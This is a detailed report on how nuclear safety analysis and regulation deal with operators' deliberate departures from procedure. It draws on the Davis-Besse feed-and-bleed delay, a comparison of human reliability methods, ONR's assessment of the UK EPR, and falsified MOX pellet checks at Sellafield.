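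The delay was therefore probably not a violation under ONR's definition, and NRC classed it as an operator error. The supervisor had a motive for breaking the rule, but he did not know that it applied. No one can say whether he would have waited if he had known. Simulator training had given him confidence in feed and bleed, and he said he would have used it if necessary. The investigators still took his reluctance seriously. They said operators would naturally hesitate before an action with major economic consequences, warned that crews at other plants might do the same, and wanted procedures to give precise instructions for such actions.

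### What HEP would have described the choice?

A risk model of this plant would include an event such as "operators fail to start feed and bleed in time". Analysts normally define "in time" by the damage they want to prevent, so a crew that misses the threshold in the procedure but acts before the core is in danger counts as successful. Operators and managers at Davis-Besse believed they had 30 minutes before they had to act. On that basis, the supervisor's wait was not a failure, because feedwater returned after about 12 minutes.

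The 30-minute deadline depended on the small electric pump also running, which was easy to overlook. In 1981 the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had calculated that if the plant lost all feedwater and the operators did nothing, the core would begin to uncover after about 37 minutes. Starting feed and bleed at 30 minutes would delay this to more than an hour after the loss. The core stayed covered only in cases where the small electric pump was running as well. The calculations assumed full power and a loss of outside electricity, so conditions on 9 June were somewhat easier. But without that pump, a crew that waited the full 30 minutes might have damaged the core while meeting what it thought was a safe deadline.

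A human error probability for feed and bleed should cover the chance that the crew acts late, which may happen because they misread the gauges, take too long over the valves, or understand the situation and choose to wait. Analysts can estimate the first two from the displays and from simulator exercises. Exercises are less useful for the third, because a shutdown in a simulator has no real consequences.

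### Errors of commission

Specialists in human reliability have long known that their models leave out some harmful decisions. They have mostly studied the problem as one of errors of commission, which are wrong actions that make a situation worse. This term only partly overlaps with "violation", which refers to whether a person meant to depart from the rule rather than to what they did.

| | Unintended | Deliberate |
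|---|---|---|
| Omission | Missing a step in a procedure | Putting off feed and bleed when you know the steam generators are dry |
| Commission | Pressing the wrong buttons at Davis-Besse | Running the Chernobyl test at 200 MW |

*Errors of Commission in HRA* (He, Andersson and colleagues, 2018) reviews errors of commission for a group of Nordic nuclear companies and the Swedish regulator. It follows Reason in listing violations separately from slips, lapses and mistakes. It then describes errors of commission as either slips or mistakes, and concentrates on mistakes because a crew that misunderstands the plant is less likely to correct itself. This leaves violations out of the analysis, although the definition of an error of commission does not exclude them.

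The same researchers surveyed nuclear companies and technical organisations in Europe, Asia, Africa and North America, and received 18 replies. Seventeen organisations answered a question about errors of commission after an accident has begun. Four modelled both the errors and their effects on the plant. Seven allowed for the errors somewhere in their HEPs, though perhaps without following the consequences, and six did not consider them. Twelve of the 18 thought their treatment of the subject should or could be better. The survey did not ask about violations, but if most organisations do not fully model wrong actions taken by mistake, few are likely to model deliberate ones.

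### How the main methods would treat a knowing delay

Suppose the display at Davis-Besse had been working, and a supervisor who knew the steam generators were dry had still decided to wait. Published human reliability methods differ considerably in how far they allow for that decision. Much of what follows comes from *Establishing the Appropriate Attributes in Current Human Reliability Assessment Techniques* (2015), a comparison of twelve methods by specialists working for the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA).

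The oldest widely used method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. The analyst divides a task into steps, takes a basic error probability for each and adjusts it for the working conditions. For fault diagnosis, the analyst reads the probability of failure from a curve that falls as the available time increases. This makes sense for a crew trying to work out what is wrong, but a crew reluctant to act may use the extra time to wait longer. THERP effectively leaves out a knowing delay because, as he and his colleagues point out, it covers slips in carrying out a response but does not look for situations that might lead a crew to take an unsafe action.

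HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, dates from the 1980s. British Energy, now part of EDF, later commissioned a nuclear version called NARA. In both, the analyst chooses a general type of task, which has a basic HEP for ideal conditions, and raises that HEP for each condition that makes errors more likely. NARA's 18 conditions include low morale and an incentive to use more dangerous procedures. These two come closer to a motive than anything in THERP, but the analyst has to judge how strongly they apply, and they change the probability of an error rather than represent a separate decision.

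SPAR-H, a simpler method the NRC developed in the mid-2000s, also starts from basic HEPs, which the analyst adjusts for factors such as stress, complexity, available time and work processes. A habit of putting off costly actions could go under work processes if the analyst knew about it. But the guidance allows an analyst with no information on a factor to treat it as normal, and the NEA warns that this can make the results optimistic. The problem is serious for violations because they often go unreported.

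The Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland developed CESA, the Commission Errors Search and Assessment method, in the late 1990s. Analysts list the actions that procedures require in different accidents, then look for situations in which one of those actions would wrongly seem necessary. By 2018 the institute had tried the method on three Swiss reactors. It is well suited to finding cases where a crew shuts down a pump because it wrongly thinks the procedure calls for it. It would miss a deliberate delay, both because the crew is omitting an action and because the crew knows what the procedure requires.

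The NRC developed ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis) partly because earlier methods rarely covered operators interfering with safety systems that had started automatically, which reviews of real incidents had repeatedly found. Analysts look for an "error-forcing context", a combination of plant conditions and influences on the crew that makes an unsafe action likely. NRC's *Technical Basis and Implementation Guidelines for A Technique for Human Event Analysis* warns about plants that leave instruments out of service for long periods, tolerate repeated instrument failures or let staff routinely bypass interlocks. An analyst visiting Davis-Besse with this list in early 1985 would have had reason to ask about the unreliable display.

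A deliberate breach can be modelled in ATHEANA if the analyst can explain why it would seem right to the crew. In this case the reasons would be an expensive clean-up and the belief that the pumps were about to start. Turning the explanation into a probability is harder. In 1999 the NRC's advisory committee found the descriptive part of the method well advanced but thought the numerical part still needed "significant development". Later versions use a formal process to collect experts' judgements, and He and colleagues note that a different panel might give very different figures.

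MERMOS, developed by Électricité de France, fits the delay best. Its analysts treat the crew, the procedures and the control room as one system, which can fail through its diagnosis, strategy or actions. They look for ways of working that are normally sensible but become harmful if continued too long in a particular situation, and they draw heavily on observations of crews in simulators. "Restore feedwater and keep feed and bleed in reserve" is such a strategy. The analyst needs to establish how likely the crew was to persist with it, but not whether the crew knew it was breaking a rule. Experts again have to supply the probabilities, however.

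The NRC's more recent family of methods, IDHEAS, divides a task into functions such as detecting a problem, understanding it and deciding what to do. The analyst estimates the chance of failure in each function, and separately the chance that time runs out. A deliberate delay could count as a bad decision or as lost time, and the analyst has to judge which applies and how likely the delay is.

EDF Energy in Britain has tried a more modest approach, which He and colleagues also describe. The analyst identifies each decision in a task, asks what wrong choices are possible, and traces their consequences with existing methods. This approach proved practical in a trial on one new safety claim and added little work. The company designed it for errors of commission, but an analyst could also ask at each decision whether anyone would have a reason to ignore the right choice.

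NEA's group rated the methods on twenty attributes, none of which concerns violations. The closest attribute is the treatment of organisational issues, including safety culture, which the group considered desirable but not essential. The group judged that only ATHEANA, MERMOS and NARA let an analyst adjust an HEP for safety culture, and some members thought no method did this adequately.

### Adding a decision to the HEP

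The arithmetic for including a deliberate delay is simple. Let *h* be the ordinary HEP for starting feed and bleed on time. Let *v* be the chance that the crew deliberately puts the action off, and *c* the chance of failure once it has done so. The overall probability of failure is

P = (1 − *v*)*h* + *vc*.

With invented values of *h* = 0.001, *v* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.3, this gives

P = 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.3 ≈ 0.007,

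or seven times the HEP in the safety case. Most of the total comes from the 2 per cent of occasions on which the crew decides to wait. Keeping *h* and *c* the same and varying *v* gives:

| How often the crew puts the action off | Chance of failure | Compared with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.001 | 1 |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 0.0013 | 1.3 times |
| 1 time in 300 | 0.002 | 2 times |
| 1 time in 50 | 0.007 | 7 times |
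| 1 time in 10 | 0.031 | 31 times |

In the 1-in-50 case, a clearer display that halved *h* would reduce the total by only about 7 per cent, whereas halving *v* or *c* would reduce it by about 43 per cent. A company might lower *v* by telling crews in advance that it will support them if they contaminate the containment to protect the core. It might lower *c* by setting a firm deadline or adding a second source of feedwater that starts quickly. At Davis-Besse, *c* depended heavily on whether restoring the electric pump would take four minutes or twenty.

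A working display would have shown the supervisor that the steam generators were dry, but he would still have had the same reasons for waiting. If those reasons were strong enough, he would have waited anyway, and the delay would have been a violation rather than an error.

This is why the multipliers in methods such as HEART and SPAR-H are a poor substitute for a separate term. An analyst could multiply 0.001 by seven to allow for a bad incentive and reach 0.007. If designers later halved the basic error rate, the result would also halve, even though the crew would be just as likely to put the action off.

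The effect is larger when a safety case claims a very low probability for two checks together. Suppose that each check fails about three times in 1,000, and that the analyst treats them as independent and claims a combined figure of 0.00001. If the people involved share a habit of skipping both on 1 per cent of occasions, the probability that both fail is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.01,

which is a thousand times the claim. A conditional HEP for the second check would not fully correct the figure. Even if the second check always failed whenever the first did, the combined probability would be only about 0.003, because the analyst's figure for the first check does not include the habit either.

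The true figure would stay within twice the claim only if the habit appeared less than once in 100,000 occasions. For a daily check, that is about once in 270 years. Showing this by observation with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300,000 consecutive checks with none skipped.

### Should analysts put a number on violations?

The main argument for making a rough estimate is that it may be closer to the truth than the zero analysts otherwise assume. The estimate can also help a company decide what to fix, as the comparison between the display and the deadline shows.

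Ordinary human error probabilities are also less well founded than they look. NEA's group found that only THERP had real statistical evidence of its accuracy, and only for carrying out actions, not for diagnosing faults. Almost no studies had tested whether different teams using the same method would reach the same answer. If a safety case can include an expert's estimate of how often crews misdiagnose a fault, it is not obvious why it should exclude an estimate of how often they put off an expensive action.

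One answer is that the chance of a violation is much less stable than the chance of a mistake. People will misread a bad gauge at roughly the same rate until the gauge is changed. But the supervisor's willingness to delay feed and bleed on 9 June depended on how soon he expected the pumps back and what a shutdown would cost, and perhaps on the telephone call from his superintendent. A week later, with the same procedure and gauges, another supervisor might have started feed and bleed at the first suggestion.

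Managers can also change the violation rate quickly. A plant manager who complains about the cost of the last shutdown may make the next crew hesitate, without any change in the task analysis. The NEA's group regarded measuring an organisation's culture and linking it to human reliability as an unsolved problem. A safety case may remain in use for years, so a violation rate estimated under one manager could be wrong under the next.

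The formula's results may also look more precise than they are. It gives 0.00698 for the first example, but two of its three inputs are guesses, and the table shows that plausible values of *v* can put the result anywhere from 1.3 to 31 times the claim. A panel of experts would probably not narrow that range much. A company that wrote "2 per cent" into its safety case might also come to regard that violation rate as acceptable.

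These are good reasons for not presenting *v* as a measured quantity, but weaker reasons for leaving it at zero. An analyst can use the formula without estimating *v* by working out how often people would have to depart from the procedure before the claim became seriously wrong. The company then has to show that they do so less often. In the feed-and-bleed example, the claim doubles if crews put the action off once in 300 times. Nobody could observe enough real emergencies to check that, but the company could still offer relevant evidence, such as precise instructions, working displays and interviews in which crews say what would make them hesitate.

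For the two checks, the equivalent figure is once in 100,000, and no evidence about people's habits could support it. The company would do better to claim a much higher probability of failure, or to replace one of the checks with equipment that the same people cannot skip.

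## The UK EPR design assessment and what the UK regulator asks about violations

In Britain, a company that relies on people for nuclear safety has to look for the violations they might commit, but in its guidance on human reliability, ONR does not ask how often they will commit them. When ONR assessed the UK EPR, a new reactor designed by the French companies EDF and AREVA, it decided in 2011 that the designers had given too little evidence on violations. In *GDA Close-out for the EDF and AREVA UK EPR™ Reactor* (2013), ONR accepted further evidence but called their treatment of design-related violations "limited".

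### What the analysis should cover

ONR expects the company to identify the reasonably foreseeable errors and violations in every task that matters to safety, work out what each might lead to, and show what would correct it in time, such as an alarm, an interlock or a check by somebody else. Where the consequences could be serious, the company should also consider violations by people already dealing with a fault, since these could make the accident worse.

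ONR warns against assuming that people will correct an error or a violation simply because they have plenty of time. The company should consider what would happen in that time, such as a new alarm or a change of shift. For a violation, a change of shift would probably help more than a new alarm, because the new crew did not make the decision and may not share the reasons for it.

At an existing plant, the analysis should describe how people actually do the work. ONR has more confidence in a walk-through of the job at the plant than in a tabletop discussion. A new design has no crews to watch, so analysts have to write down their assumptions about how people will work, and someone has to check those assumptions later.

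ONR's *Procedure Design and Administrative Controls* (2022) takes a similar approach to administrative controls. A company should first show why equipment could not reasonably do the job, then understand the potential for violations of the control and the safety culture in which people will use it. ONR suggests three levels of procedure use, depending on the task: following the procedure step by step, referring to it at intervals, or having it available if needed. Working without an open procedure, which Embrey found to be common, is clearly a violation only where the company requires step-by-step use.

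ONR's human reliability guide also contains a checklist for inspectors who review reactors. It covers misaligned equipment, misdiagnosed faults and links between one human failure and the next, but not violations. An inspector who worked mainly from the checklist could accept an analysis that left out violations, although ONR says the list does not replace the rest of the guide.

### A duty to consider risks that are not obvious

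Violations also matter under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Section 2 of the Act protects a company's employees, and section 3 protects other people its work may put at risk. In a footnote, ONR explains that UK courts have not limited these sections to obvious risks, and that employers have, in effect, a duty "to think deliberately about things which are not obvious". ONR concludes that risk assessments must go beyond the obvious dangers of people acting outside their training and procedures.

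A company therefore cannot excuse a gap in its analysis by saying that no sensible worker would have committed the violation. At Tokaimura, for example, few people would have guessed that a crew would use the precipitation tank, but the size of the order was a warning. However, ONR asks only for analysis in proportion to the risk, and only of violations that a company could reasonably foresee. It also does not say that a company must calculate a probability to meet this duty.

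### When is compliance "assured"?

For existing plants, paragraph 633 of ONR's assessment principles looks stricter, since it allows credit for operators' actions only if "appropriate written procedures exist and compliance with them is assured". If this were taken literally, no plant could pass, since researchers have found departures from procedure almost everywhere they have looked. ONR's guide on procedures is more realistic, calling for a "reasonably practicable process" for assuring and demonstrating compliance, which should include what managers expect of their staff. The evidence might include records of completed work, regular audits and observation of people using the controls.

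Stricter discipline would not necessarily improve that evidence. ONR's *Human Factors Integration (HFI)* (2023) notes that companies that fail to reduce errors may put more emphasis on individual accountability. ONR thinks this can be counterproductive because it encourages a culture of blame and leaves the underlying causes in place. People who expect blame are also less likely to report their own violations, so a company could record fewer violations while compliance got worse.

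Paragraph 633 belongs to ONR's rules for design basis analysis, which tests a plant's defences against a list of faults without calculating the risk. The separate rules for probabilistic safety analysis give an open-ended list of human errors at each stage of an accident, but the list does not mention violations. Compliance is therefore a condition for taking credit for an action, and once a company has met it, its risk model normally includes only errors. A violation rate of zero can thus enter the safety case without anyone having argued for it.

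The rules for severe accidents are more relevant to deliberate violations. ONR wants operators of the most hazardous plants to consider that a safety measure "could be circumvented", and to look for further ways of limiting the damage. This analysis starts from a plant where something has already gone wrong, whatever the cause, so it does not depend on predicting who might bypass which safety measure.

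### The UK EPR in 2011

ONR examines new reactor designs through Generic Design Assessment, which is separate from any plan to build at a particular site. The UK EPR is a pressurised water reactor, and EDF is building two of them at Hinkley Point C in Somerset.

ONR's *Step 4 Human Factors Assessment of the EDF and AREVA UK EPR™* (2011) concluded that the designers had not made an adequate safety case for human factors. Much of their material came from Flamanville 3, an EPR in France, where regulation of human factors was significantly different. Their main risk model contained 257 human failures, of which 189 involved someone mishandling a manual valve before a fault. They had supplied detailed task analyses for only four human-based safety claims.

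EDF and AREVA argued that they had reduced the potential for violations as far as was reasonably practicable, but ONR wanted more evidence. It included violations in a formal issue, along with misdiagnosis and poorly supported claims about operators' actions. The designers had to resolve the issue before anyone could start safety-related construction of the nuclear island, the part of the plant that includes the reactor.

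ONR still did not object to the design going ahead. The EPR had developed from reactors with long operating records, and ONR thought designers could usually fix human factors problems later without disturbing major structures. This argument is fair for displays and labels but weaker for violations that people commit because a valve is hard to reach, since moving pipework late in a project is expensive.

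### Checklists, workshops and operating experience

ONR distinguished violations with design causes, such as hard-to-reach equipment, from those with operational causes, such as time pressure or conflicting goals, and it concentrated on the design. Many of the motives in the earlier cases were operational. Dyatlov was trying to save a test in the middle of the night, and the supervisor at Davis-Besse hesitated because of the clean-up and the long shutdown. The crew at Tokaimura had both kinds of motive, because they wanted to finish early and the column was awkward to use with its low drain valve. A good design review might have caught the problem with the valve.

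EDF and AREVA held workshops in which specialists went through tasks with a checklist of prompt words. They also searched experience from existing plants for violations and ways to prevent them. They relied on ordinary measures against error too, such as making equipment easy to reach, which should also remove some of the reasons for violations.

Workshops of this kind can work well if participants know the unofficial methods used at existing plants and are willing to describe them. Measures against error are less reliable for preventing violations, because only some, such as easy access, also make violations less tempting.

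ONR considered the approaches appropriate but found that the lack of detailed design information had limited their effect. The approaches produced some defences against particular violations, but these were working practices for a future operator to adopt rather than changes to the reactor.

The only credible violation the designers found for the period after a fault was that operators might skip ahead in the procedure to carry out a key action early. ONR accepted that this was always possible but thought the planned way of working gave enough protection. Under what EDF calls the state-oriented approach, operators follow procedures according to the condition of the reactor, without first having to identify the fault. One operator carries out the actions, another is responsible for strategy, and a safety engineer is a third member of the team.

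An analyst who considered Davis-Besse would have looked for the opposite behaviour, in which a crew puts off an action it dislikes. The UK EPR's risk model also takes credit for feed and bleed, the method the Davis-Besse supervisor was reluctant to use. Extra people in the control room help only if they speak up and the person in charge listens. At Davis-Besse, an operator twice suggested feed and bleed.

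### What ONR left to the future operator

ONR closed the issue in March 2013, judging that the designers had done enough about violations for that stage. It added that the designers could usefully have searched earlier and more systematically for violations known from existing plants, and dealt with them in the design. The reactor's eventual operator would have to consider violations again as it settled the details and specified the equipment to buy.

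EDF and AREVA recorded their unresolved human factors questions, including those about violations, in a register with 194 entries. ONR required the future operator to deal with every entry, or justify an alternative, before pouring the first structural concrete.

Leaving the operational causes until later made sense because ONR and the designers had agreed to exclude staffing, training and operating procedures from the assessment. But a concern about violations is easy to overlook among 194 entries. ONR now warns that the significance of such entries may be lost if project managers alone decide when to close them, and it wants human factors specialists to oversee the process. If an assumption proves wrong, the company must reassess its effect on the safety case. The assumption that crews will follow a procedure is particularly hard to test until there are crews, when the reactor is nearly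 finished.

### Where the numbers stop

To close the issue, ONR had asked only for qualitative evidence, leaving its questions about the probabilities for later. The figures it had reviewed in 2011 came from a 2009 model, which assumed that both the procedures and the training would be "well written and complete". The figures depended just as much on crews following the procedures.

The model's results also make it possible to estimate how much violations would matter. For the most important actions, the designers calculated how many times more often the core would suffer damage if the crew always failed to carry out the action. Call this factor *R*, and suppose that crews deliberately leave the action undone, or put it off until too late, on a fraction *v* of occasions. If nothing else changes, the core damage frequency is multiplied by

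1 + *v*(*R* − 1),

so it doubles when *v* = 1/(*R* − 1). Applying this to four of the actions gives:

| Action | Claimed chance of failure | Core damage frequency if the crew always fails | Violation rate that would double it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start fast cooldown within 30 minutes | 0.043 | 3.9 times | 1 in 3 |
| Start feed and bleed within two hours | 0.0081 | 9 times | 1 in 8 |
| Start low-pressure injection within two hours of losing the cooling chain | 0.0021 | 33 times | 1 in 32 |
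| Refill or connect the feedwater tanks within six hours | 0.0001 | 350 times | 1 in 350 |

If crews delayed feed and bleed until too late once in 50 times, core damage would become only about 16 per cent more frequent. If they left the feedwater tanks alone once in 1,000 times, it would become about 35 per cent more frequent, but a crew with six hours and help from a crisis team has no obvious reason to do that. On these figures, an occasional violation affecting one action would not overturn the case for the reactor.

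The table treats each action separately, but a crew with a reason to delay one action may have the same reason to delay another. EDF and AREVA tested a similar effect for errors by assuming total dependency between operators' actions, so that one failure made the next certain. The core damage frequency rose by 41 per cent. This test did not cover a shared decision to depart from the procedure, because it left the chance of the first failure unchanged.

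Looking for violations is still worthwhile when the calculated risk is low. Some companies argue that a plant would meet its risk target even if people always failed, and so needs no detailed human reliability analysis. ONR objects that this argument overlooks practical improvements and may create a culture that accepts human error. The calculation is more useful for testing how far the results depend on assumptions about operators' behaviour. In its principles, ONR already asks companies to justify those assumptions and do this kind of analysis, which could include violations.

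The human performance limiting value, a floor on combined human error probabilities, is the nearest thing in ONR's guide to a numerical allowance for violations. It allows for errors that nobody predicted, and could cover shared influences such as a habit of cutting corners. But the floor only stops a company from claiming too much reliability for its staff, and does not measure how often the crews at a particular plant skip a step. ONR also advises companies not to add up several supposedly independent administrative controls to claim an unrealistically high level of protection.

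Regulators can ask about violations earlier with the next design, from the start of its Generic Design Assessment, because ONR's current human reliability guide covers companies at that stage. In September 2026 the government directed them to begin this assessment for X-energy's Xe-100, a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment* (2026). ONR's guide also says that new designs should aim to rely less on human performance, which would leave fewer safety actions that people could skip.

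## Falsified fuel checks at Sellafield and the UK licence conditions

Companies can offer ONR records of completed work as evidence that their staff follow procedures. Workers for the state-owned company British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL) falsified such records at a fuel plant at Sellafield, in north-west England. At various times between 1996 and 1999, they copied old measurements into a spreadsheet instead of entering new ones. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), ONR's predecessor, judged the fuel safe but concluded that the falsification "could not have occurred had there been a proper safety culture".

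### The check that workers falsified

The plant, the MOX Demonstration Facility, made mixed-oxide fuel from plutonium and uranium for reactors abroad. Staff loaded ceramic pellets about a centimetre across into metal tubes. A pellet that was too wide would not fit, and one that was too narrow could move around and might make the tube collapse.

POST's *Mixed Oxide Nuclear Fuel (MOX)*, a briefing for Parliament from April 2000, describes how BNFL checked the pellets. A laser measured each one at three points, and the plant rejected any that were the wrong size. Workers inspected the rest by eye, then remeasured about 5 per cent of the accepted pellets and typed the results into a spreadsheet. Workers falsified this last check, which the customer had requested.

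In the Japanese order, the sample was 200 pellets from each lot of 3,000 to 4,000, according to *Critique of NII Report on British Nuclear Fuels MOX Fuel Quality Control* (2000), by the Japanese campaign group Green Action with Greenpeace. Copying an earlier lot's results could save a worker 200 measurements.

POST and a ministerial answer in Parliament (Hansard, 2000) describe an early case, from 1996, in which workers had checked a lot of German fuel and it had passed. Someone then accidentally deleted a set of the results, and the next shift filled the gap with figures from an earlier lot. Deleting the data was an error, but replacing it with another lot's figures was a violation.

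### How it came out

On 20 August 1999, a member of the quality control team noticed that the data for successive lots looked alike. This person worked for an employment agency, which the NII's report left out but a minister later confirmed in Hansard (2001). Plant managers heard about the similarities on 25 August. On 3 September one worker admitted falsifying data, and another said he had known about it. BNFL told the NII a week later, on the day it learned that the Independent newspaper was about to publish the story.

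Ships carrying fuel to Japan had left Europe in July. Nuclear Engineering International's *BNFL starts again* reported that BNFL's first investigation found this fuel had gone through all the correct checks. This finding was wrong, and by mid-December the NII had told Japanese officials that four of the eight assemblies delivered were affected. The World Socialist Web Site (2000), a partisan source, put the number of suspect lots at 31.

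Four of the plant's five shifts were involved to some extent. In its report, quoted by Nuclear Engineering International, the NII blamed a "systematic management failure". It could not establish a motive, but thought that the tedium of the job, the plant's poor layout and the ease of altering the computer data had all contributed.

Workers also had reason to think the manual check was unimportant. BNFL's instruction manual called the laser measurement the "total pellet inspection" and the manual measurement an "additional inspection". The customer, Kansai Electric, thought this wording was misleading. Siemens, which ordered the German fuel, and the German inspection body TÜV treated the laser measurement as part of production and only the manual sample as quality control. As in Hollnagel's efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, the workers could save effort by relying on another check, here the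 laser measurement.

Green Action offered a different explanation, that BNFL could not reliably make pellets of the agreed size. Siemens had relaxed its tolerance from 10 to 13 micrometres because too many pellets failed. Kansai also found that workers had turned some out-of-limit pellets through 90 degrees to get an acceptable reading. Boredom does not explain the turning well, since turning and remeasuring a pellet takes extra work. But boredom could explain the copying, which saves the same effort whether or not the pellets are within limits.

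### Was the fuel safe?

The NII considered the fuel safe because the laser had measured every pellet. In March 2000, after the NII had published its report, it emerged that BNFL had been taking all three readings within about 2 mm of the centre of each pellet, although the pellets were 13 mm long. BNFL had agreed this with its customers in 1995, but the NII did not know. The chief inspector told a parliamentary committee that the position of the readings made no difference to safety.

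According to Green Action, seven lots passed the laser measurement and then failed the manual check. The NII's office replied that the two checks could give different results for several reasons. The German fuel had spent almost three years in a reactor without trouble, so the NII was probably right that the danger was small. But if the manual check was catching faulty pellets that the laser missed, copying its results removed more protection than the NII had assumed.

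### The consequences

BNFL dismissed four workers, according to POST, or five, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and its chief executive left. The NII kept the plant shut and said BNFL would have to remove the plant's managers and replace or retrain the operators. The government delayed its plan to sell 49 per cent of the company.

Kansai refused new business with BNFL until July 2000. BNFL agreed to pay Kansai £40 million and take back the fuel at its own expense, as a minister confirmed in Hansard (2001). In Germany, the owner of the Unterweser reactor shut it down to remove the BNFL fuel.

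### What the licence requires

The NII investigated because the falsification breached BNFL's nuclear site licence. Every such licence carries the same standard conditions, which ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) reproduces. Besides Condition 27, on safety devices, seven are particularly relevant to deliberate departures from procedure:

| Condition | What the company must do | What an inspector can examine |
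|---|---|---|
| 12 | Use qualified people for work that may affect safety, and authorise those who control it | Training, appointments and what people know about their role |
| 17 | Run a management system that gives safety due priority | Quality arrangements, audits and the independence of checkers |
| 23 | Keep operations within the safety case's limits at all times | The limits, how often staff check them and who reviews the results |
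| 24 | Carry out operations that may affect safety according to written instructions | Logs, the instructions and the work itself |
| 25 | Keep adequate records of operation, inspection and maintenance | Whether records are complete and accurate |
| 26 | Have qualified people control and supervise operations that may affect safety | Whether supervisors know how staff do the work |
| 28 | Regularly inspect, maintain and test plant that may affect safety | Schedules, test results and signed reports |

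Condition 23 has the strictest wording, requiring compliance "at all times". ONR explains in its inspection guide that this may mean one check per shift if the safety case justifies it. ONR can also agree to suspend an approved rule temporarily, which lets a company lawfully depart from it.

The manual pellet check would probably not have counted as an operating rule under Condition 23, because the customer had asked for it and ONR tells inspectors to challenge operating rules that serve commercial aims instead of safety. An inspection under this condition would more likely have concerned limits such as the number of plutonium containers allowed in a glovebox. However, ONR wants compliance records to be evaluated by people who did not make them. Someone in quality control found the copying through a similar check, by comparing one lot with the next.

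Under Condition 24, ONR expects companies to detect and report failures to follow instructions. Its March 2026 guide advises inspectors to look for such failures in the logs, raise them with the people concerned, and ask whether the company has changed the instruction to make a repeat less likely. It also advises them to visit the workplace and have staff talk through the task. At Sellafield, the spreadsheets would have looked complete, and few workers would have copied data in front of an inspector. Asking what the shift did when results went missing might have revealed more.

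ONR has since inspected the same plant under several of these conditions. In 2019 its inspector questioned the people authorised under Condition 12 to control operations. They clearly understood their responsibilities and the limits of safe operation, according to ONR's *Readiness inspection to inform the permissioning decision to implement the MDF PCM* (2019). But such questions test what people know rather than whether they follow procedure, and the workers who copied the data presumably knew how to measure pellets.

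Condition 26 offered a better chance of discovery, because a supervisor who spent time at the bench might have noticed how quickly 200 results appeared. The NII was already worried about supervision at Sellafield, where the number of incidents had risen in the first half of 1999. It carried out a team inspection of supervision that September, but HSE later explained that this covered the reprocessing and waste plants, not the plant where the fuel checks were falsified.

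An inspection under Condition 17 could have exposed a weakness in BNFL's system even if it had missed the copying. TÜV had complained in December 1994 that quality control at the plant was not independent enough of production. But the NII gave quality assurance for this fuel a low priority because it saw it as a matter between BNFL and its customers.

Condition 28 concerns the plant, not its products. If BNFL had treated the laser as equipment that mattered to safety, an inspector examining its tests might have learned that it measured only the middle of each pellet, but the tests would not have shown that anyone was copying the manual results.

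### Can records prove compliance?

Condition 25 requires adequate records, but a complete record is poor evidence that someone did the work. If workers measure nine lots and copy the results for a tenth, the company still has ten complete spreadsheets, as it would if they had measured all ten or none. An inspector who checks only for missing records therefore cannot tell how often workers skip the measurements.

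The numbers themselves can be more informative, because real measurements vary. Suppose that two unrelated readings agree one time in five. The chance that 20 in a row agree is then

0.2²⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁴.

At one reading per pellet, the 392 lots bound for Kansai's Takahama plant would contain 78,400 sample readings. A matching run could start at about three billion pairs of places in those readings, but the expected number of chance matches is only about 0.00003. A single run of 20 readings that matched another would therefore be strong evidence of copying.

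The test finds copied figures only in the places it checks. HSE's statisticians missed one falsified lot because their method did not allow for someone copying a large block of figures into a different part of the spreadsheet. Searching for identical runs also would not catch a worker who typed in plausible invented numbers.

Kansai used a better method, comparing the manual results with the laser measurements for the same lots, and found 16 lots with especially large differences. A worker would also need to know the laser results to fake manual results that passed this comparison. Records are more convincing when an inspector can compare them with data that the same people did not produce and cannot easily alter.

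The NII recommended sending the manual measurements straight to the computer, which would prevent workers from copying old results. Workers could perhaps still measure one good pellet repeatedly. Automatic records can also be wrong. At about the same time, the French manufacturer COGEMA reported a software fault in its own secondary pellet tests.

Inspectors may find untidy records easier to spot than false ones. ONR's *Springfields Works* (2026) gave the Lancashire fuel site amber ratings for its operating and accounting records of nuclear material. Amber lies between green, which means no formal action, and red, which warns of possible enforcement. It does not imply falsification. The copied spreadsheets at Sellafield were complete and within limits, and might well have been rated green.

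### How intent affects enforcement

ONR can respond to a breach with advice, an enforcement letter, a legally binding notice or direction, or prosecution. *ONR Enforcement Management Model*, published by Foy (2018) as chief nuclear inspector, sets out the method for choosing between them. An inspector first rates the risk from the possible harm and the state of the controls, then rates how clearly the law or official guidance defines the standard the company has missed. Together the two ratings give a minimum response.

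An inspector may then choose a stronger response if the company has a poor record, if ONR has little confidence in it, or if it is deliberately avoiding legal requirements for commercial gain. ONR also normally prosecutes when there has been reckless disregard of safety, or when someone has wilfully given false information or intended to deceive "in relation to a matter which gives rise to significant risk".

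In a case like Sellafield, if an inspector accepted that the laser kept the possible harm minor, even a complete failure of the manual check would rate only as a moderate risk. The minimum response would be advice or an enforcement letter, and the deceit alone would not meet the usual test for prosecution. The inspector could still go further, given BNFL's recent incidents and its delay in telling the regulator. ONR can also treat a breach as a compliance failure instead of a risk, which can lead to a notice. In 2000 the NII had more leverage than a letter would have given it, because BNFL needed its agreement to reopen the plant.

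ONR can also act against individuals. An inspector may give an employee a verbal warning, which is taken into account if there is a later breach. Before prosecuting an employee, ONR should consider what part that person played and what the employer did. It can prosecute directors or managers under the Health and Safety at Work Act only if the company has broken the law through their consent, connivance or neglect.

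### Punishment and honest reporting

Dismissing people who falsify safety records is easy to defend, because other staff and the regulator rely on those records and would have little reason to trust them if the company tolerated false entries. After the scandal, BNFL adopted a "zero tolerance" approach to wilful breaches of safety rules. HSE acknowledged the company's efforts to improve, according to Personnel Today's *BNFL’s tougher new work culture wins HSE’s praise* (2001). This is weak evidence that punishment helped, because BNFL also reorganised its management and created a single safety system for the site. The North Sea study also gave little support to punishment.

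Fear of blame can keep people from reporting a colleague's violations as well as their own. One worker at Sellafield knew about the falsification but said so only after the investigation began. With four shifts involved, others may have known too. The agency contractor who raised the alarm may have had less job security than BNFL's own staff but had not made the false entries.

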